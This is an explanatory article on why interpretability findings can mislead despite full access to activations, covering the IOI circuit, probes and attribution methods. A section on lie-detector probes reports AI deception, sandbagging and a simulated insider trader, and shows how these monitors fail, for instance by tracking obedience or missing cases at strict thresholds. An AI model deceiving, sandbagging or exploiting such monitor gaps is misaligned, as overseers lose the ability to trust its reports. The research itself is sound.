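# Sources of error in interpretability despite full access to every activation

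## What full access gives, and what it leaves undecided

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, and try to describe in human terms the procedure those numbers carry out. Researchers can read every activation, overwrite it and run the network again. Even so, published explanations have turned out to be wrong, or true of much less than they first seemed to cover. The errors usually arose when researchers inferred how the network works from what they had measured, and rarely from missing data.

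### How a transformer computes

Much of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and returns a probability for every possible next token. It first uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, called an embedding. Each token position then carries a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

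A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. At position $i$, a head compares a query vector, computed from the stream at $i$, with a key vector from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. A softmax function turns the match scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head then adds to the stream at $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O,$$

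where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that training has fixed. The weights settle where the information comes from (a head "attends to" a position when the weight is large). The matrices settle which part of it the head passes on and in what form. The other part of the layer, the MLP block, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed output vector scaled by the result.

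After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the embedding. We can then ask how much a single head added to the logit of a single vocabulary item. Each term still depends on the others, because a normalisation step rescales the final stream by an amount that depends on the whole vector. A head's term also omits any effect the head had by changing the input to later components.

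### What full access means

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Chris Olah, compares studying the insides of artificial networks with studying brains. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, with limited choice of which ones, and the recordings contain noise. A complete wiring diagram of a brain would still omit the strength of each connection, and even whether it excites or inhibits. Optogenetics lets experimenters temporarily silence or activate neurons with light. But every brain has different neurons, so a second laboratory cannot check a claim about a particular cell, and the first laboratory soon loses access to that cell too.

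None of this holds for an artificial network. Researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs, read all the weights, delete a component or set it to any value, and give a colleague an exact copy of the model. They can also run the same input twice, changing one number the second time, and attribute any difference in output to that change.

Olah also said that it remains hard to work out what a neuron computes. A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs may detect a dog's head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something that merely tends to appear in the same photographs. An experiment can distinguish between two such hypotheses once someone has proposed them, but nobody has a list of all the functions a neuron might compute, so the right hypothesis may never be tested.

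### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the field's most familiar worked example. It examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes one kind of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, while "John", the subject, appears twice. The researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, a list of 100 first names, and short lists of places and objects. Each name, place and object was one token long.

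Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which equals the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts its mean was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so how well GPT-2 small performs IOI depends on the metric. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI prompts. The two results need not conflict if accuracy there requires the right name to outrank the entire vocabulary, since a model can rank "Mary" far above "John" and still rank another word higher.

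Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. A set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour is called a circuit.

| Class of head | Number | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
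| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write down its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one, and signal the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
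| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend like name movers, but lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value, the circuit still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left the MLP blocks running and did not work out what those blocks contribute. They also could not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

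### A microprocessor with every transistor in view

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to a system whose workings were already understood, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3510 transistors and their wiring, and built a simulator accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording could therefore observe every transistor and wire, and disable any of them. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of animal behaviours.

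In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time into its "on" state and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. For 1565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped exactly one (the published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors). Someone who did not know the chip could conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to adders and other simple parts, and their importance for one game would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

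Other analyses had similar results. Some transistors switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as a visual neuron responds to a stimulus, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct connection to that brightness. A method that compressed all the activity into six components recovered the chip's clock and its read-write signal. These signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip executes an instruction. None of the analyses produced the kind of description an engineering student would give, of a machine that fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit.

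More data would not have fixed this. Starting a game uses many functions at once, so a lesion that prevents it may have damaged any of them. The transistor was also too small a unit of analysis, and none of the analyses looked for larger parts arranged in a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording note that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some.

It is debatable how far the lesson from the microprocessor applies to trained networks. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" advises caution about generalising from processors to brains, and a trained network differs from both. As a remedy, the paper suggests controlling exactly what code the chip runs while a part is broken. The indirect object identification (IOI) task comes close to that. Its templates isolate one narrow skill, and the paired prompts differ only in their names, so the effect of intervening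 on an attention head is easier to interpret than the effect of disabling a transistor during Space Invaders. But the templates don't settle which units to analyse, and a researcher who starts from attention heads will get an answer in terms of attention heads.

### Readable, influential, or performing a step

Calling a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor" is a mistake about what kind of claim an experiment supports. A researcher may claim that a property can be read from an activation, that changing the activation changes the output, or that the component performs a stated step of the computation. Each claim is stronger than the one before. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that each needs its own evidence, and that both neuroscience and interpretability have often failed to distinguish them.

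An activation can contain readable information that no later component uses. For example, experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those regions predict how people categorise it. Language models likewise carry grammatical information that their task does not require.

When an intervention changes behaviour, the effect reflects both the target and the reaction of everything connected to it, so several accounts of what the target does may fit the same effect. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted song at once, while permanently destroying the same region caused a deficit from which the birds recovered. The sudden intervention had disturbed regions downstream.

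An experiment can support a claim about which step a component performs only if different steps would produce different results. In the IOI work, for example, Wang and colleagues observed that name mover heads attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. When they replaced what these heads send directly to the output with what the heads send on a prompt containing three unrelated names, the logit difference fell sharply, so the heads matter. Neither result shows that the heads copy the name. To test that, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through a head's matrices as though the head attended to nothing else, and checked which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five in over 95% of cases for every name mover, against less than 20% for an average head.

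Their test of the S-inhibition heads goes further. These heads might steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the place where "John" first stood. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which one kind of information was wrong and the other intact, and inserted the heads' outputs from those prompts into an ordinary run. With the information about the word scrambled, the logit difference went from 3.55 to 2.45. With the information about position reversed, it went to −0.99, and the model now favoured "John". With both reversed it reached −3.16. The formula

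$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

fits all six combinations that they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for correct position information and −1 for reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ does the same for the word, with 0 for scrambled. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the word. Simply deleting the heads would have shown that they matter and left this question untouched.

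Some classes in the table have weaker support than this, so the claims in the diagram differ considerably in strength. Earlier work had described induction heads as continuing repeated text by raising the logit of "B" after "A B … A". In IOI they seem to supply a position instead, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues also skipped the checks on the weights that would have confirmed what the duplicate token and induction heads do.

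### Four ways for an explanation to fail

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues sort the field's errors by cause. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotional content. They had tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

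The salmon illustrates estimation error, in which a result depends too much on chance or on incidental choices such as the sample or the random seed. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Testing each one for a correlation with a meaningless label at the usual 5% threshold will produce about seven false positives. The usual remedies are larger samples, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests.

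Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Suppose a researcher allows only circuits of attention heads and knocks out every MLP block after the first layer. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small cannot do indirect object identification (IOI) at all in that condition. A search among such circuits would still return the highest-scoring one, but it would very likely be poor, and readers couldn't tell if the report left out its score.

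A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when an accurate measurement does not support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, may identify a word's part of speech from a middle layer with high accuracy. Much of that information is already present in the token embeddings, before any layer has run, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the network has worked out the grammar by that point. A comparison with a randomly initialised network can reveal this problem.

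*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper's example is a network small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Deleting just one of the nodes, by setting it to 0, leaves the output correct for every input, so $A$ alone and $B$ alone each look like the circuit. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't settle which one is right, because the two nodes are interchangeable, and sampling more inputs would give the same tie.

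A different experiment distinguishes the candidate explanations. If we set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the explanation that contains only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that contains only $A$, leaving the circuit with both nodes. Full access makes both experiments easy to run. In a two-node network, it is obvious which experiments to run, but in a large one, where redundant pathways may be active on some inputs and inactive on others, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

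## Reading activations with probes

Researchers first used probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to look for grammar in language models and objects in image classifiers. They now also train probes to detect falsehood and deception, hoping to monitor deployed systems.

### Training and scoring

To build a truth probe, a researcher collects a few hundred true and false statements, runs the model on each, and records the residual stream at one layer and one token, often the last. Each statement becomes a vector $h$ with thousands of entries. A linear probe multiplies these entries by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

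$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximize the probability of the correct labels, often with a penalty on large weights. The network does not change. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space that papers often call the "truth direction".

The researcher then tests the probe on statements held out of training. Accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Many recent papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks them exactly backwards.

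The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three reasons a probe's good score can mislead. The probe may itself have learned the task, it may respond to something that merely accompanies the property, or the network may never use the information the probe finds.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Activations have so many dimensions that a linear probe can fit almost any labels. In Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 entries. Suppose we record it for 400 statements and label each by tossing a coin, with $y_i = 1$ for heads and $y_i = -1$ for tails. A probe fits these labels perfectly if $w \cdot h_i = y_i$ for every statement. These 400 equations in 4,096 unknowns have a solution unless some activation vector is a weighted sum of the others, so there is a perfect probe for each of the $2^{400}$ possible labellings. Even with 8,192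 statements, twice the number of dimensions, a probe without the constant $b$ could typically classify every statement correctly for half of all labellings.

Probes can fit real labels perfectly just as easily. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

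Testing on held-out data reveals when a probe has only fitted noise. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 activation vectors from each of three models that process both images and text. Probes trained on these labels averaged 48 to 49% accuracy on held-out data, and none exceeded 53% at any layer. Probes trained to detect a real difference, whether the model had seen the image, peaked at 99% or more.

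A shuffled-label control needs to be scored the same way as the real probe. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to separate right from wrong medical answers. For each of four models, they report the layer that did best on the test data, with a mean AUROC of 0.775. Their shuffled-label result, 0.488, is an average over all layers, and choosing the best layer would have raised it too.

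Held-out data is also less of a safeguard when the same words appear in both training and test sentences. A part-of-speech probe could memorise that "table" is usually a noun, as long as the activations reveal which word it is. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, using the same 45 tags as for parts of speech. A word keeps its random tag wherever it appears, so a probe can get the tags right in new sentences, but only by memorising them. They define

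$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have memorised most of its answers. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second gave a selectivity 5.4 points higher.

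Later papers dispute how to use this measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a high control score must come from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random tags, although the paper's other tests indicated that the method learns little by itself. The score could instead come from the activations, because activations that identify a word also determine its random tag. Control tasks are therefore better for showing how much a probe could have memorised than for ranking probes.

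### Information the network does not use

Even when a probe only reads out information already in the activations, that information may play no part in the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They then probed for tense, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after this training and 82.9% after training on an equally large sample of mixed tenses.

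Most of the tense information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the scores were 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also gave networks a toy task, comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, so a network can retain a property that is irrelevant to its task.

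One response is to remove the property and see whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the activations so that the probe could no longer read anything from them, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's final step to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

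Probes could identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut that accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal affected word prediction, though six is a small number for such a test. BERT could also see the word it was predicting in this experiment. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point.

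Removing a property can also damage other information in the activations. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations to erase grammatical relations, such as which word is the subject of a verb. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared it with two methods that remove fewer dimensions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, computed from average activations. LEACE is proven to leave no linearly readable information about the label. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing equally many random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

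| Method | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection, 2020 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| Repeated projection, 2025 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the 2025 repetition, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the original method could not show that BERT uses those two. The gentler methods did more harm than their controls every time. BERT seems to use this information, but much less than the drop to 12.3% suggested.

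A property may also be easiest to read in one part of a model but affect the output most in another. When *LEACE* (2023) erased part-of-speech information at different layers of BERT, word prediction changed only mildly until layer 8 and worsened most at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found similar mismatches in image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but replacing the activations there with those from another image had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count.

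### Probes that track something else

Horses tend to appear with grass in photographs, and cars with roads. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe can detect a concept from such associations alone by building deliberately misaligned probes. They first trained an ordinary horse probe and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses. The second probe's training data contained no horses, but they tested it on images that did.

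Across all 148 concepts, the misaligned probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The misaligned and ordinary probes also had similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two concepts that share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44. Images generated to strongly activate the car probe contained vegetation and stretches of road, and the building probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

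Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues define spurious features broadly, as any that predict a concept without being necessary for it. An image that fools a horse probe may show a cow, and legs and fur are real features of horses, so these results do not mean that most of a probe's accuracy comes from scenery. The researchers also found that moving activations along the dog probe's direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, so that probe had picked up something about dogs.

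Lie detectors are prone to similar confusions. A model trained to be honest usually tells the truth, follows its instructions and writes probable text at the same time, so a probe may detect any of the three. To separate them, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant. A user would receive the same false content whether or not playing a role counts as lying.

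In the simplest test, each answer comes after the system prompt (the standing instructions) that produced it. A probe could then get a perfect score by detecting the character's prompt and ignoring the answer. In the shared-prompt test, true and false answers both come after the character's prompt. In a separate compliance test, the true answer breaks the instructions and the false answer obeys them. For example, if the instructions require square brackets and the question is "What is 7+6?", the true answer is "(13)" and the false answer is "[11]". The AUROC scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. All rows except the last are earlier designs.

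| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
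| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe, with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Eight of the nine earlier probes did worse than guessing on the compliance test, seven of them with an AUROC below 0.2. The ninth had already ranked ordinary answers backwards. Scores so close to zero show a systematic error: these probes rated almost every wrong answer as more truthful than the right one, as we would expect if they were tracking obedience. The AUROC of the probe with the most training data, 129,776 replies, fell from 0.906 to 0.032.

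Results varied more on Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, where some of the same designs passed. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 on compliance but 0.171 in the shared-prompt test. It also passed the paper's tests for two other confounds, how probable an answer is and what the character believes, so something else must have caused its errors.

The new probe's training data includes questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, a model might be told to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" then counts as honest even though it disobeys the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues chose this data to separate honesty from obedience, so the probe's perfect compliance score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 in the shared-prompt test is stronger evidence, because none of the characters in that test appeared in the training data.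 The probe is still weak in some cases, such as a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3, where its AUROC is 0.693.

### Transfer to new data

A probe can also fail on a new kind of deception even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Two involve a simulated trader who has used inside information. The probe scored 0.874 on the trader's answers when questioned and 0.706 on the trader's report. It scored 0.606 on the third dataset, which covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the test domains scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging.

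The better probes used only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, so those directions contained the necessary information. Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from the test domains to search for the directions that transferred best. A probe fitted only to role-play data, using 8 to 15 of these directions, reached 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on sandbagging. Using the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using the full probe.

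Choosing directions is harder without labels from the new domain. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each direction from examples and judge whether it would generalise. The 19 directions it rated highest scored 0.881 on the trader's report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. They tested one model and one source of training data, and did not check whether the model uses these directions.

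How much a probe's performance drops on a new dataset also depends on what changed. Mishra and colleagues varied one thing at a time. Rewriting exam questions as patients' messages, clinical notes or casual posts lowered AUROC by 0.095 on average, and moving to new medical specialties lowered it by 0.031. Moving to other exam collections lowered it by 0.12 for one collection and by 0.21 for a harder one, on which the probes scored 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting the harder collection's questions in the original style did not help. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how that collection's wrong answers were constructed.

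Negation can make a truth probe rank false statements above true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements, with nearly perfect results from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while probes from the middle layers generalised well. Accuracy on the original statements did not reveal this difference.

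These failures do not rule out a general truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the domains together scored high on each of them.

### What a good score supports

A high held-out score shows that, on data of that kind, a simple function of the activations separates the labels. Such a probe can be useful even if nobody knows what it responds to. It needs only one pass through the model and can produce a prediction before the model generates any text. The medical probes scored 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC higher than a check on whether repeated answers agreed. On the two larger models, though, the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked if the answer was correct did about as well as the probes.

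Before claiming that the network has computed the property, a researcher must at least show that the wording of the input doesn't reveal it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) checks this with a classifier that is given only short character sequences from the text. If the classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's score isn't evidence of anything beyond surface wording.

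A monitor also needs a threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still perform badly at a strict one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that raised them on 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe may help an auditor, but it does not measure Gemini's internal state.

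Testing a claim about what the network uses requires an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the direction of a published truth probe into learned features and deleted different sets of them. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily those that affected the model's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues identified many more of the features that did when they also considered how features activate on real inputs, but they still had to delete features to tell which ones the model used.

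## Scoring components by attribution

Deleting a component and running the model again shows directly whether the output depends on it. But each deletion needs its own run, and researchers may have millions of features to test. Attribution methods replace most of those runs with a calculation that gives each input or component a score for its contribution to one output. Methods define "contribution" differently, and many mistakes come from treating a score based on one definition as if it measured another.

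### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $f$ changes when input $x_i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Multiplying the gradient by $x_i$ estimates how much the output would fall if $x_i$ were set to zero. The estimate is good if $f$ is nearly a straight line between zero and the current value of $x_i$, but it can be badly wrong if $f$ levels off in that range.

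The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 1 whenever its inputs sum to at least 1. At the point $(1, 1)$ they sum to 2, so a small change to either input doesn't affect the output, and both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Gradients and single deletions therefore give each input a score of zero, although the two together account for the entire output.

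Integrated gradients was designed with such cases in mind. It starts from a baseline $x'$, often an input of all zeros, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The line from the baseline $(0,0)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and zero afterwards, so each input scores ½. The scores add up to $f(1,1) - f(0,0) = 1$, a property called completeness. SHAP, another popular method, averages how much an input adds to the output over every order in which the inputs could be introduced. Here the first input introduced adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again scores ½.

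Giving each input half the credit is reasonable, but deleting one input never changes the output by a half. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of $(0,1)$, the sum of the inputs never drops below 1, so integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of zero.

### Attribution patching

Inside a network, researchers often replace one activation with the value it takes on another input, an experiment called activation patching. Attribution patching estimates the result without running the experiment. If a component's activation is $a$ on the first input and $a'$ on the second, and $L$ is a measure of the output such as the logit difference, then

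$$L(a') - L(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

with the gradient taken at $a$. One run on each input and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, provide estimates for every component. Patching GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads individually would take 144 further runs. *ADAG* (2026) gives this saving as the reason why recent work on circuits has turned to gradients.

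The approximation has the same problem with saturation. In the example, it predicts that replacing either 1 with a 0 changes nothing, which is correct if only one input is replaced but wrong if both are. Starting from $(0,0)$, it predicts that replacing either 0 with a 1 changes the output by 1. That is also correct for one input, but for both inputs the predictions add up to 2, while the true change is 1.

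| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum | True effect of changing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input at $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleting one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution patching, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In practice, gradient attributions often match measured effects well. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) shifted each input of a transformer by one standard deviation on synthetic data and found that the effects correlated strongly with gradient attributions, especially when the data followed linear rules. *FlyHack* (2026) ran a harder test on a vision model whose wiring follows a biological map of neural connections, replacing 604 connections one at a time and comparing the measured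 effects with attribution scores. The attribution methods ranked the important connections highly whichever baseline they used, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the replacement each method was set up to imitate.

A method that ranks connections well on average can still miss important ones. *FlyHack* listed the 20 most important connections for each of 20 combinations of model and behaviour. Even with the replacement matched, integrated gradients ranked 127 of these 400 connections outside its top 40, and the simpler first-order method ranked 72 outside. Researchers who use such scores to select a circuit may therefore get different circuits from different methods.

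### Saliency maps from random networks

Image researchers had used gradients for years to draw saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its score. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph may not explain why the network answered "bird", even if it looks convincing, because an edge detector also outlines the bird without using any information about the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively until the whole network was random, and compared the maps before and after. For the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. A second test compared maps from the original network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients passed these tests,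 but according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two methods with attractive maps, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were independent of both the weights and the training data.

The choice of images can confound these tests, because a correct map and an edge map may look much the same when a picture contains only one object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave maps clearly different from those of a random network. The test therefore did not favor either method on these images.

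Developers of new methods still use the randomisation test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomising the weights of an image classifier called HiT greatly changed its maps. Passing the test rules out only maps that ignore the network, and for ordinary photographs nobody has a correct map to compare with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers have also altered images to change the saliency map without changing the prediction.

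### An impossibility theorem

A score that depends on the weights can still fail to show how the output responds to a change in the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

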